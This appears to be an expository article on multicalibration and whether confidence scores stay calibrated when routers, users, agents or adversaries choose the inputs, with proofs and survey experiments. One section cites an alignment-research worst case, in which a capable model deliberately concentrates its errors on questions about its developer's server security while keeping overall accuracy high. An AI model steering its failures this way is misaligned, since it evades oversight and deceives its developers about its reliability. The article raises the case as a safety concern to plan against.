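# Can uncertainty estimates stay honest when the input distribution is chosen strategically?

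## What a confidence score promises, and what changes when someone picks the inputs

A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that a predictive system attaches to an answer as an estimate of the chance that the answer is correct. Weather services attach such scores to rain forecasts, lenders to loan applications, and developers of language models increasingly to individual answers. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) describes a provider that uses the score to decide whether to show an answer as it stands, add a warning or withhold it. Researchers usually check such scores on a fixed collection of examples. Once a score is in use, though, somebody chooses the inputs, and a score that was right on average over the collection can be badly wrong on the inputs they choose.

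Let x be an input, p(x) the confidence that the system reports on it, and y the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. With a language model, x can include more than the question. Fedorova and colleagues include the prompt, the model's written-out reasoning and its response, and the score can depend on anything in x.

The usual standard for p is *calibration*: among inputs that receive confidence v, a fraction v of the outcomes are positive. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of rain forecasts. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, it rains on exactly 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. Calibration is a weaker property than matching the true probability of y given x, which is the ideal Roth starts from in a set of lecture slides, *Task Specific Uncertainty Quantification*. True probabilities are unbiased conditional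 on any event. Nobody has access to them, so one settles for a score that is unbiased on a chosen list of events. For plain calibration, the list contains only events of the form "the score was v".

The common measure of failure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Take the gap between confidence and outcome frequency at each confidence value, weight it by how often the score takes that value, and add up:

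ECE = Σ over v of |E[1{p(x)=v}·(v − y)]|

Here 1{p(x)=v} is 1 when the score equals v and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the *source distribution*, the distribution of inputs that the labelled data came from. Real scores take many values, so practitioners group them into bins before computing the average. Guy and colleagues consider the binned estimate irreparably flawed on finite samples, because wide bins hide errors and narrow bins give noisy estimates. Theorists often avoid the problem by studying predictors with finitely many possible values.

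A low ECE is also easy to achieve with an uninformative predictor. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) points out that a predictor that always outputs the overall average of y is calibrated. Learning this predictor takes no more data than estimating one mean.

### An 80% that is right and useless

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, 500 in arithmetic and 500 in law, and reports 80% confidence on every one. It gets 475 of the arithmetic questions right (95%) and 325 of the law questions (65%). In total, it gets 800 of 1,000 right, so the score is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero.

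Now a law firm starts using the model and sends it only legal questions. The firm reads 80% and gets 65%. The model is the same and so are its answers; all that changed is which questions arrive. (An accountant who sends only arithmetic has the opposite trouble, and spends time double-checking answers that are nearly always right.)

This kind of failure first drew attention as a fairness problem. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) considered a lender who gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying, equal to the community's average. This score is calibrated on that community, but it still shuts out the members who would have repaid. They proposed requiring calibration within many subpopulations at once.

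A *group*, in the sense used from here on, is a function g of the input, with values from 0 to 1, that marks or weights a subpopulation. "Legal question" is a group, with g(x) = 1 on law and 0 elsewhere. Groups may overlap, so the same question can count as legal, long and badly spelled. *Multicalibration* is calibration that holds within every group of a chosen class at once, up to an error ε. Written out, the multicalibration error is

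MC = max over g of Σ over v of |E[g(x)·1{p(x)=v}·(v − y)]|

and the demand is that MC be at most ε. Definitions vary from paper to paper (Fedorova and colleagues square the gaps, for instance), but this version is the ECE formula with g(x) inserted, followed by a search for the worst group.

In the example, the legal group's term is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.65) = 0.075, and the arithmetic group's is 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.95) = −0.075. Both have an absolute value of 0.075, so MC is 0.075. The ECE is zero because it doesn't separate the groups, so the two terms cancel. A score that is multicalibrated for these two groups, and has no other information, would report 95% on arithmetic and 65% on law, so the firm would see the accuracy it actually gets.

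MC is 0.075 even though the firm is off by 15 points, because the formula multiplies each gap by the group's share of all inputs, here one half. Dividing by that share recovers the gap a member of the group experiences. For a group with 1% of the inputs, a gap of 50 points adds only 0.005 to MC.

Requiring calibration on every conceivable group would amount to requiring perfect predictions, which no small sample of labelled examples can support. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead require it on sufficiently large groups that a limited class of computations can pick out from the data, such as combinations of four attributes or small decision trees. A richer class gives a stronger guarantee.

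A weaker condition, *multiaccuracy*, requires only that average confidence match average outcome in every group. In notation adapted slightly from *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025), |E[g(x)·(p(x) − y)]| must be small for each g. This already rules out the flat 80%, since average confidence on law is 0.80 and average accuracy is 0.65. But multiaccuracy places no separate requirement on inputs with a particular score, and this can be exploited. *Panprediction* (2025) gives a small counterexample with two equally likely inputs, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1, and a single group that contains both. A predictor that assigns 1 to the first and 0 to the second is wrong every time, yet it is perfectly multiaccurate because its average prediction and the average outcome are both one half. It is not multicalibrated, because the outcome is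 never 1 among inputs with score 1.

*Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) notes that if the class includes the constant group, g(x) = 1 everywhere, the multicalibration error is at least as large as both the multiaccuracy error and the ECE. A small multicalibration error therefore implies that the other two are small, but the converse does not hold. Multiaccuracy, unlike multicalibration, lets positive and negative gaps at different scores cancel before taking the absolute value.

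The arithmetic-and-law numbers are made up, but real scores behave like this. Fedorova and colleagues studied a predictor of whether answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight language model, are correct. They had already multicalibrated it over topics. On held-out computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80%, it looked well calibrated, with average confidence of 76.1% and accuracy of 74.7%. Then they split these answers by whether the model's reasoning had considered several plausible answers. Accuracy was 50.0% when it had and 90.6% when it had not, though average confidence was almost the same (75.6% and 76.4%). This example covers one topic and one band of scores and was chosen to illustrate the effect, so it does not show how common such splits are. It does show that a seemingly sensible class of groups (topics, here) can miss a 40-point difference in accuracy between answers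 that can be told apart by reading the model's reasoning.

### Who does the picking

The *selector* is whoever or whatever decides which inputs reach the confidence score. The *selection rule* gives the probability that the selector keeps a given input, and the *selected fraction*, γ, is the share of the source distribution that the selector keeps. The law firm keeps legal questions with probability 1 and arithmetic with probability 0, so its γ is 0.5. The selectors around deployed language models are harder to reason about than the law firm.

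Many of the systems that pick a model's inputs are routers. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys systems that send each query to one model from a pool, mostly to save money, and cascades, which try a small model first and escalate to a larger one when the reply looks inadequate. In both cases, software determines which queries each model ends up answering. Such software has been in mass use for some time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on conversation type, complexity, need for tools and stated intent, and OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as users switching models and measured correctness.

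Users also choose inputs, based on beliefs that may be wrong. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, model a person who tries a few questions, generalizes from the results, and then uses the language model for whatever they now believe it can do. Suppose two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good as the first on every question. But a user may rightly conclude that the first is good only for arithmetic and wrongly conclude that the second is good at all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers from the second. Vafa and colleagues prove that whenever one model dominates another in this way, and neither is always right or always wrong, some way of choosing questions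 makes the dominated model come out ahead.

They also collected 18,972 examples of people revising their guess about one question after seeing a model's answer to another. For most random pairs of questions, nobody changed their guess. They found that where mistakes have serious consequences, larger models could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short interaction left people overconfident in them. The models in that study are old, and they simulated deployment using the survey data, but the mechanism does not depend on the models' age. The distribution of questions depends on the model, so a company that ships a new version may unintentionally change how its users choose questions.

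The third selector is the model itself, when it works as an agent that takes many steps toward a goal. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), at each step the agent reports a confidence that should match the probability that the whole task will eventually succeed, given the history so far. The target is eventual success because long tasks allow many valid paths, which makes it hard to define whether a single step was correct. The history includes the agent's own earlier actions, so its choices determine which histories it has to score. An early decision to rewrite a configuration file, for example, can lead to situations that rarely occur in the labelled runs. People who train robots by demonstration have long known about this problem. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that a small early error can take the learner to a state that no demonstration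 covered, which leads to further errors.

Agents' scores are poor to begin with. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. This gap is overconfidence on average, which ordinary calibration would catch. It doesn't show that the agents' choices of situation caused the error, and the two problems need separate treatment.

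### What the selection rule gets to see

Whether a guarantee holds depends less on who selects the inputs than on what information the selector uses. Moslem and Kelleher sort routers partly by the information they use: the query alone, facts about the available models, signals from the response such as its confidence, or feedback gathered over time. Selectors in general can be sorted in a similar way.

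The simplest rules, such as the law firm's or that of a router that reads only the query text, use the input alone. They produce *covariate shift*, a change in which inputs occur while the chance of each outcome given the input stays fixed. *HappyMap* (2023) expresses this condition as E[y|x] being the same in the source and target distributions. This is the favourable case because the labelled data remain correct about every input and only the mix has changed. *Multicalibration Boosting* (Ye and Li, 2026) shows that a multicalibrated score's calibration then carries over to the extent that its class of groups can represent the change in mix.

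Other rules use the reported confidence. A firm might forward only legal answers with a score of at least 0.9, or a cascade might escalate everything below that. These rules define a *prediction-dependent group*, whose membership depends on the reported confidence as well as on the input. Since p(x) is computed from x, the input alone determines membership as long as p is fixed, but the group changes whenever somebody adjusts the score. For example, correcting p on the answers above 0.9 leaves a different set of answers above 0.9. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues faced this problem in designing their algorithm, which has to keep correcting sets of inputs that its own earlier corrections redefined.

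A selection rule may also compare candidates. If a system drafts many answers to one question and keeps the one with the highest score, whether it keeps an answer depends on the other answers' scores. *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that scores that are reliable for single answers become unreliable for answers selected this way.

Other selection rules use past rounds. OpenAI's router learned from which answers users had abandoned, and an opponent might probe a system for a week, note where it is overconfident, and send more inputs of that kind. A fixed selection rule can't describe this behaviour, because the rule in round 50 depends on what happened in the previous 49.

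The last kind of rule uses information the predictor doesn't have. Suppose two associates at the law firm try every question first, and the firm sends the model only those on which they disagree. The text of a question doesn't show whether they disagreed. If the model gets 65% of legal questions right overall but only 40% of the contested ones, a score of 65% is the best anyone can do from the text, but it is far too high for the questions the firm sends. No group defined on x separates contested questions from the rest. This is not covariate shift, because the chance of a correct answer given x has changed. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) calls such changes concept shift and attributes them to missing variables and confounding.

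Acting on a forecast can have the same effect. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a system that predicts congestion on a network link. If operators reroute traffic because of the prediction, the congestion never occurs and the prediction is wrong.

### Errors that land where the system wants them

Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, have their own reason to care about selection. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that funds and conducts such research, set out an alignment agenda that relies on what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will meet some specification, such as honesty, given enough data, training time and model capacity. When such proofs rest on learning theory, they usually guarantee success in all but a small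 fraction of cases. The agenda notes that standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed according to the underlying data, but that in the worst case for safety, a sufficiently advanced model could "strategically control the failures".

Suppose a system answers 99.9% of a million questions correctly, and 200 of the questions concern the security of its developer's own servers. If the 1,000 errors fall at random, the expected number among those 200 is 0.2. If the system can choose which questions it gets wrong, it can answer all 200 incorrectly, make the other 800 errors elsewhere, and still be 99.9% accurate overall.

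According to *Learning Theory*, a research page from the UK AI Security Institute, continuously training a system on the inputs it meets in use reduces the mismatch between training and deployment. However, this bounds only the average error, so individual errors can still occur. The page also raises the question of whether an adversary could exploit the errors that today's oversight methods leave. These concerns are about what a capable system could do, and the institute presents them as a worst case to plan for.

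Multicalibration replaces one average over all inputs with an average in each of many groups, so errors are less likely to go unnoticed. Someone would still have to include "questions about the servers" in the class of groups, or choose a class rich enough to contain it. Even that may not be enough, because the 200 questions are only 0.02% of the million. If the score is 99.9% on all of them and every answer is wrong, they add about 0.0002 to MC. A very good predictor might have an ε of 0.01, and it could meet that bound with all 200 answers wrong.

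## Why multicalibration survives selection by rules in its class

The division that recovers a group's gap from its term in MC also turns the definition of multicalibration into a guarantee about selected inputs.

### The basic inequality

Write the selection rule as w(x), so that the selected fraction is γ = E[w(x)]. Suppose the selector looks at x, perhaps tosses a coin, and uses nothing else that bears on the outcome. The average of any quantity f over the selected inputs, written E_sel, is then a weighted average over the source distribution:

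E_sel[f(x,y)] = E[w(x)·f(x,y)] / γ

The calibration error on the selected inputs is the ECE formula with E_sel in place of E. Substituting gives

ECE_sel = (1/γ) · Σ over v of |E[w(x)·1{p(x)=v}·(v − y)]|

The sum on the right is exactly what w would contribute to MC if w were a group. It can be one, since groups and selection rules are both functions of the input with values from 0 to 1. If w is in the class, the sum is at most ε, and therefore

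ECE_sel ≤ ε/γ

The law firm's rule contributed 0.075 and kept half the inputs, so its error is 0.075/0.5 = 0.15, the 15 points from before.

Nobody has to know in advance which rule the selector will use. A hostile selector can study p, search the whole class for the group where p does worst, and select that group. The inequality still holds, because ε already limits the worst group in the class. The selector can, however, go for a small γ. With ε = 0.01, the limits are:

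| Fraction of inputs kept (γ) | Calibration error allowed (ε/γ) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 20% | 0.05 |
| 5% | 0.20 |
| 1% | 1.00 |

An error limit of 0.20 means that answers marked 80% could be right only 60% of the time, and a limit of 1 rules out nothing. Errors this large can occur within the guarantee. If the score is 20 points too high on a group with 5% of the inputs, the group's term is 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, which an ε of 0.01 permits. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.02 on that group would take an ε of 0.001, which requires many more labelled examples.

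The inequality also covers selectors who bring their own inputs instead of filtering a stream. Let ρ(x) be the *density ratio*, which is how many times as common x is among the selector's inputs as in the source distribution. If ρ never exceeds some number M, then keeping each source input with probability ρ(x)/M reproduces the selector's mix exactly, with γ = 1/M. A customer who asks some kind of question twenty times as often as it appears in the source data is therefore in the same position as a selector who keeps 5%. Ye and Li give the result in this more general form, where any nonnegative function h in the class defines a shift and the error after the shift is at most the multicalibration error divided by E[h(x)].

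### Rules the class can only approximate

Few selectors will use a rule that is exactly in the class. Suppose instead that w is a weighted sum of groups plus a remainder:

w(x) = a₁g₁(x) + … + a_k g_k(x) + r(x)

Put this into the formula for ECE_sel. At each confidence value v, the expectation splits into one piece for each group and one for the remainder. Summed over v in absolute value, the piece for group j comes to at most |a_j|·ε. The remainder's piece comes to at most E|r(x)|, because |v − y| never exceeds 1 and each input has only one score. So

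ECE_sel ≤ (ε·Σ|a_j| + E|r(x)|) / γ

In the earlier example, half the questions are law and half are arithmetic. Suppose both subjects are groups in the class and ε is 0.01. An accounting firm sends every legal question and one in five arithmetic questions, so its rule is 1 × law + 0.2 × arithmetic, with no remainder. The weights sum to 1.2 and γ is 0.6, so the error is at most 0.012/0.6 = 0.02. This guarantee is as good as the law firm's, even though the class contains no group for the mixture.

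Suppose the law firm holds back its tax questions, which make up 2% of all inputs, and the class has no group for tax. The firm's rule is then the legal group with a remainder of −1 on tax, so E|r| is 0.02 and γ is 0.48. The limit becomes (0.01 + 0.02)/0.48, or about 0.06, and two thirds of it comes from the tax remainder.

If the firm sends only the tax questions, the guarantee disappears. The whole rule is now remainder, so E|r| and γ are both 0.02, and the limit is E|r|/γ = 1. Using the legal group to approximate the rule makes the limit even higher. The same 2% remainder would be tolerable if the selector kept half the inputs, because it would then add only 0.04 to the limit.

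The limit also depends on the size of the weights. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* proves that the groups on which a predictor has exactly zero multicalibration error form a linear space, so any weighted sum of them also has zero error. When ε is above zero, each group can add error of up to ε times the absolute value of its weight. A rule that the class can express only as ten times one group minus ten times another therefore has a limit of 20ε/γ, even with no remainder.

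### Average confidence, or confidence at each level

The same steps work for multiaccuracy, but they lead to less. If w is in the class and the multiaccuracy error is at most ε, then

|E_sel[p(x) − y]| ≤ ε/γ

This limits only the gap between average confidence and the average outcome on the selected inputs. Suppose a score assigns 90% to half of the firm's 500 legal questions and 40% to the other half, and the model gets 65% of each half right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 65%, so the score is perfectly multiaccurate on law. But if the firm files the 90% answers unread, 35% of them will be wrong instead of the expected 10%.

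Multicalibration rules this out, because with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.5 the calibration error on the legal questions could be at most 0.02, and here it is 0.25. Multicalibration also limits the error at each confidence level. If a fraction q of the selected inputs has score v, the outcome frequency among them differs from v by at most ε/(γq). If the legal questions are split evenly between two scores, the limit is 0.04, so a score of 90% would mean an outcome frequency of at least 86%. If only a tenth of the legal questions had that score, the limit would be 0.20, so the guarantee is weak for rare scores for the same reason it is weak for rare groups.

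### Universal adaptability

Sometimes people only need an average. A health researcher may have detailed records from one hospital and want to know the rate of some outcome across the country, or at fifty other hospitals whose patients differ in age and income. Survey statisticians have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly by *propensity scoring*.

The method needs labelled data from the source population and unlabelled data from the target, meaning people's characteristics x without the outcome y. It pools the two samples in equal parts and fits a model of e(x), the chance that a person with characteristics x came from the source. It then averages the source outcomes, weighting each person by (1 − e(x))/e(x). If people with characteristics x are three times as common in the target as in the source, e(x) is 1/4 and each of them counts three times. With the true e(x), these weights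 equal the density ratio ρ and the estimate is unbiased.

Propensity scoring needs a new sample and a new model for every new target. In *Universal adaptability* (*PNAS*, 2022), Kim, Kern and colleagues asked whether one predictor, built from source data alone, could replace all these models. The user would apply the predictor to an unlabelled sample from the target and average its predictions. They call a predictor *universally adaptable* if, for every target, the error of this average is at most β more than the error of propensity scoring with the best model from a chosen family Σ.

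A perfect predictor would qualify trivially, as Kim and Kern, in *Universal Adaptability*, a set of slides on the work, point out, but nobody can learn one. Their alternative is to anticipate only the shifts that Σ can describe. For each candidate σ in Σ, they put the weight function (1 − σ(x))/σ(x) into the class of groups. If the predictor's error on every such function is at most α, the theorem gives

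β ≤ α + Δ

where Δ is the average distance, over the source population, between the weights from σ and the true weights. When Σ contains the true propensity score, Δ is zero and only α remains.

This is the approximate inequality again, with a single group of weight 1 and a remainder whose average size is Δ. γ does not appear because the weights are density ratios, which already include the division by γ. The weights can be large as a result. A target that corresponds to keeping 5% of the source has weights of up to 20, and requiring an error of at most α on a function that large is as demanding as requiring α/20 on the same function rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

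Kim and colleagues define multicalibration by comparing only averages within each group, which is multiaccuracy. They note that this is enough for their theorem because the target is an average, and that full multicalibration gives a stronger theorem.

### What the surveys showed

Their main test used two American health surveys, with NHANES (20,050 adults) as the source and NHIS (19,738 adults) as the target. The task was to use characteristics such as age, sex, income, smoking and general health to estimate what share of the target sample died within 15 years. Both surveys are linked to death certificates, so the estimates could be checked. The samples differ a lot in composition. The source is 43% white and the target is 76% white, and people aged 75 or over are twice as common in the source. Mortality was 27.67% in the source and 17.57% in the target.

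The predictor was a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Kim and colleagues corrected it for multicalibration using source data only, with a form of linear regression (ridge regression) to search for groups where it was off. One competitor, a hybrid, trained a forest on source data already reweighted towards the target. Errors are in percentage points:

| Target population | Source average | Propensity scoring | Hybrid | Plain forest | Multicalibrated forest |
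|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 10.10 | 2.37 | 0.35 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| White | 18.55 | 3.53 | 0.19 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 4.14 | −4.00 | −1.30 | −0.66 | −0.52 |
| Aged 18–24 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 5.18 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Aged 75 and over | 4.22 | 3.53 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 2.19 |

The multicalibrated forest was trained without data from the target, yet its overall error was much lower than that of ordinary propensity scoring. Much of the improvement came from the forest itself, which cut the error to 1.11 without multicalibration. Multicalibration then roughly halved the remaining error.

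The subgroup results matter more here, because restricting attention to one subgroup is a selection rule. Multicalibration reduced the forest's error in 11 of the 12 subgroups that Kim and colleagues report. The exception was people aged 75 and over, for whom the error rose from 0.51 to 2.19 percentage points. An error of a few points can also be large relative to the true rate. Actual mortality among people aged 18 to 24 was 2.23%, so an error of 1.76 points means an estimate of about 4%, nearly double the actual rate.

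In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues tested extreme shifts. The source data were 31,319 online opt-in interviews collected by the Pew Research Center, and the outcome was whether a person had voted in the 2014 midterm election. They estimated the propensity score between these interviews and 20,000 observations from high-quality surveys, then raised the odds to increasing powers to create stronger artificial shifts. They used three kinds of propensity model: a logistic regression, a logistic regression with interactions between characteristics, and a decision tree.

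Propensity scoring stayed nearly unbiased even under extreme shifts, but its estimates varied widely because a few people received enormous weights. Trimming those weights made the estimates less variable but brought back error under extreme shifts. The forest multicalibrated with ridge regression had low error throughout. The forest multicalibrated with decision trees did well when a tree had generated the shift, but had considerable error when a logistic model had. Each forest was multicalibrated for its own class, but the decision-tree class approximated the logistic shifts badly, which made the E|r| term large.

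Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024), in *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, applied the idea to predicting how much a medical treatment would change a given patient's outcome. They consider a hospital that has no machine-learning team and adopts a risk tool built elsewhere, using patient data it can't inspect. Their guarantee covers the average bias of the predicted effects in the new population, which can be zero even when the predictions for individual patients are far off. They measured squared error in experiments, where their method was competitive. They also report that specialized methods use data more efficiently when the population does not change.

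### From averages to intervals

A user may want a range for an outcome rather than a probability, such as a figure that a repair bill will exceed nine times out of ten. *Conformal prediction* methods output a set of answers that contains the true one with a stated probability. *HappyMap* extends universal adaptability to such sets by replacing the difference p(x) − y in multicalibration with a term that equals 1 if y lies above a lower limit l(x) and 0 otherwise, minus the target frequency 1 − δ. The rest of the argument still holds, provided the outcome varies continuously and isn't too concentrated around single values.

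On an unseen target, coverage differs from 1 − δ by at most α + β, where β is the root-mean-square distance between the true density ratio and the nearest function in the class. For a 90% coverage goal, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.03, coverage on the target lies between 86% and 94%. An earlier method by Tibshirani and colleagues required the exact density ratio, while HappyMap requires only a class containing a function close to it. Applying HappyMap twice gives an interval with both a lower and an upper limit.

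Correct average coverage in every group is a weak guarantee. A system could ignore x, output a range containing every possible value 90% of the time and an impossible range the other 10%, and still have exactly 90% coverage in every group. Requiring correct coverage at each value of the reported limit as well fixes this, and is the same step that leads from multiaccuracy to multicalibration.

Accuracy is much harder to guarantee than calibration or coverage. *Bridging Multicalibration* includes a theorem that a multicalibrated predictor is also nearly as accurate as possible after a covariate shift, if the class is rich enough. But the constants make the theorem impractical to apply. For a predictor with ten possible scores, bringing the average squared error within 0.03 of the best achievable would require a squared multicalibration error of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.

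### What boosting adds

Ye and Li's 2026 theorem concerns predictors built by boosting, which repeatedly looks for a group where the score is off and corrects it. The theorem extends the earlier guarantee in two ways. First, calibration within groups can survive the shift, not just calibration overall. This requires the class to contain the product of each anticipated shift with each group of interest. If the law firm wants the score to be right on long questions among those it sends, the class has to contain "long and legal", not just "long" and "legal" separately. Second, the source data may come from several populations, each with its own density ratio to the target.

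They also show that boosting can protect against more rules than it directly searches. When run to its limit, it leaves no error on any function it could build by adding up the ones it searches over. If it searches a fixed list of groups, this adds only their weighted sums, but if it searches small decision trees, it adds many more functions, since sums of small trees can approximate complicated shapes.

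In practice the procedure stops early, and the stopping rule affects how large the calibration error can be when a rule selects few inputs. Ye and Li divide each violation by the root-mean-square size of the function that exposes it, which is √γ for a yes-or-no group with share γ. Under their conditions, the gap between average confidence and average outcome on that group is then at most 2α/(κ√γ), where κ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the largest remaining violation that the search reliably finds. With α = 0.01 and a perfect search, a rule that selects 5% of inputs can have an average gap of at most 0.09, compared with 0.20 under the basic inequality. This tighter bound requires greater precision on small groups for the same α.

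In their simulations, Ye and Li tested the corrected predictors on irregularly shaped subgroups and reweighted populations that nobody had listed in advance. Searching with decision trees reduced bias and squared error substantially, while linear regression and constant corrections helped little. When they hid the features that distinguished the groups, no search method reduced the bias much. They suggest trees as the safer default when little is known about the coming shift. The Pew experiment is a reason for caution about that advice, because the tree search was the one that failed there. A developer who has some idea of how selectors will behave would do better to design the class around it.

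### Two assumptions

All of these guarantees require the selected inputs to occur in the source data. A selector who only filters the source distribution always meets this condition, but one who brings in new inputs may not. If the firm starts sending questions on Portuguese maritime law and the labelled data contain none, the density ratio is infinite and no γ above zero describes the rule. Kim and Kern write on a slide headed "Not a Panacea" that "multicalibration cannot create information". Propensity scoring fails in the same situation, because the source has no matching examples to give extra weight to.

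The other assumption is covariate shift, which means that selection leaves the chance of each outcome given the input unchanged. The first step of the derivation relied on this, because the selector used x and nothing else that bears on y. If selection changes those chances, the average size of the change over the selected inputs is added to the limit. For the questions on which the law firm's two associates disagreed, this can add as much as 25 points to ε/γ.

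Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, bounds how often a yes-or-no predictor is wrong on the new inputs, without assuming fixed chances. The older bound is the sum of the predictor's error on the training data, a measure of how much the inputs have changed, and λ, the smallest combined error of any single rule in a reference class on the old and new data. Stavropoulos shows that for a multiaccurate predictor the first term drops out, up to a small ε. If the best rule in the class is wrong 10% of the time on both populations and the change in inputs accounts for 3 points, the limit falls from 33% to about 23%. But λ depends on outcomes in the new population, so a user without labels from that population cannot compute it.

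## How a multicalibrated confidence score is built, and how it has worked on language models

The guarantee in the last section applies to a score that is already multicalibrated. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave a procedure for producing such a score by repeatedly making small corrections, using a class of groups and a sample of labelled answers. Their version starts with a confidence of one half for every input, but the procedure can start from any score. It doesn't change the language model that wrote the answers.

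### The correction loop

The loop works on *cells*. A cell is the set of inputs that belong to one group and currently share the same confidence value, such as legal questions with 80% confidence.

1. Search for a cell where the score and the outcome frequency differ by more than a set tolerance.
2. Move the score in that cell to the outcome frequency.
3. Repeat until no cell of reasonable size is off by more than the tolerance.

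In the arithmetic-and-law example, every question starts with a confidence score of 80%. The model gets 65% of the legal questions right, so the first correction lowers their score to 65%. The second raises the score for arithmetic questions to 95%, and the loop stops.

When groups overlap, one correction can spoil another. Suppose the class also contains long questions, half of the legal questions are long, and the model gets 55% of the long legal questions and 75% of the short ones right. After the first two corrections, the cell "long, 65%" is 10 points too high, so the loop moves it to 55%. That leaves only short questions in the cell "law, 65%", and the model gets 75% of them right. This cell was accurate before the move and is now 10 points too low, although the scores still in it haven't changed. It therefore isn't obvious that the loop ever stops.

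### Why the loop ends

The proof tracks squared error, the average of (p(x) − y)², which is also called the Brier score. In a cell with score v and outcome frequency u, it equals

E[(v − y)²] = (v − u)² + u(1 − u)

The second term comes from the spread of the outcomes, and no single score for the cell can reduce it. Moving the score from v to u removes the first term. This correction changes no score outside the cell, so if the cell holds a share m of all inputs, mean squared error over the whole distribution falls by m(v − u)².

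Each of the first two corrections in the example lowers squared error by 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.01125, and together they take it from 0.16 to 0.1375. The correction to long questions lowers it by another 0.0025, and the repair this correction requires lowers it by 0.0025 more. A correction can worsen the calibration of a particular cell, but it always lowers squared error.

This limits the number of corrections. If a yes-or-no group contributes more than ε to the multicalibration error, the sum of m|v − u| over its cells is above ε, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of m(v − u)² is above ε². Correcting all the group's cells at once therefore lowers the squared error by more than ε². Squared error starts at 1 or less and can't go below 0, so there can be at most 1/ε² such rounds, or 10,000 for an ε of 0.01.

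Hébert-Johnson and colleagues correct one cell at a time and set a tolerance α for the gap in each cell, however small the group. They ignore cells that hold very little of their group and allow for noise in the estimated frequencies. If confidence values are spaced λ apart and every group makes up at least a share γ of the data, each correction lowers squared error by at least α³λγ/16. For α and λ of 0.1 and groups of at least 5%, this bound allows up to 3.2 million corrections.

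The same argument shows that multicalibration need not make a score less accurate, because any substantial change the loop makes to a score reduces its squared error. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) points out that the predictor does become more complex, since each correction adds a piece to it. In *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024), the program saves its corrections in a list and applies them in order to each new input. The length of that list depends on how many corrections the loop made, so a class with millions of groups can still produce a compact predictor.

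All this assumes that the algorithm has access to the true frequencies. With a finite sample, it reuses the same labelled examples to check cells that its earlier corrections created, so it can fit noise. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with guess-and-check queries. The algorithm submits its current score for a cell and receives a frequency, with noise added, only if the guess is clearly wrong. Because these answers reveal little about any single example, the researchers can prove that the corrections also hold on new data.

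Ye and Li found in simulations that, with finite data, improving calibration on groups can reduce overall accuracy, and that stopping the loop early helps control this. They also found that a random forest often had lower squared error than a linear model but larger bias on subgroups, so an accurate score can still need correcting.

### What the search costs

The first step of the loop takes most of the computation. The algorithm can check every group when the list is short, but 100 yes-or-no attributes give about 63 million groups defined by the values of four attributes.

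An alternative is to treat the search as a learning problem, where each input at a given confidence value v is labeled with its error, y − v. If the score is too low for a group, the labels in that group average above zero. Finding the worst group means finding the rule in the class that best agrees with the labels. Doing this without assuming that any rule agrees with them well is called *agnostic learning*, and a weak form of it is enough. If some rule in the class correlates noticeably with the labels, the learner only has to return a function, inside or outside the class, that correlates with them a little. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show how to use any such function to correct the score and lower its squared error.

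They also prove the converse, that anyone who can multicalibrate over a class can do weak agnostic learning on it. Agnostic learning is known to be hard, so multicalibrating over rich classes is hard too. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are classes for which the running time must grow as some power of the number of groups. The number of labelled examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so a developer may have enough data to multicalibrate over a huge class but not enough computing time.

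One might hope to save time by settling for the weaker condition of multiaccuracy. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, prove that this doesn't avoid the problem. Their paper, from November 2026, counts how many times an algorithm for one task has to call an algorithm for another. Leaving out constant factors, the counts are:

| Goal | Procedure called | Number of calls | Status |
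|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | Agnostic learner | 1/ε² | Known before |
| Agnostic learning | Multiaccuracy | 1/ε⁵ | New |
| Multicalibration | Weak agnostic learner | 1/ε⁶ | Known before |
| Multicalibration | Conditional multiaccuracy | 1/ε³ | New |

The main result, in the second row, is that a fast method for multiaccuracy would give a reasonably fast method for agnostic learning on the same class. Multiaccuracy is therefore hard wherever agnostic learning is.

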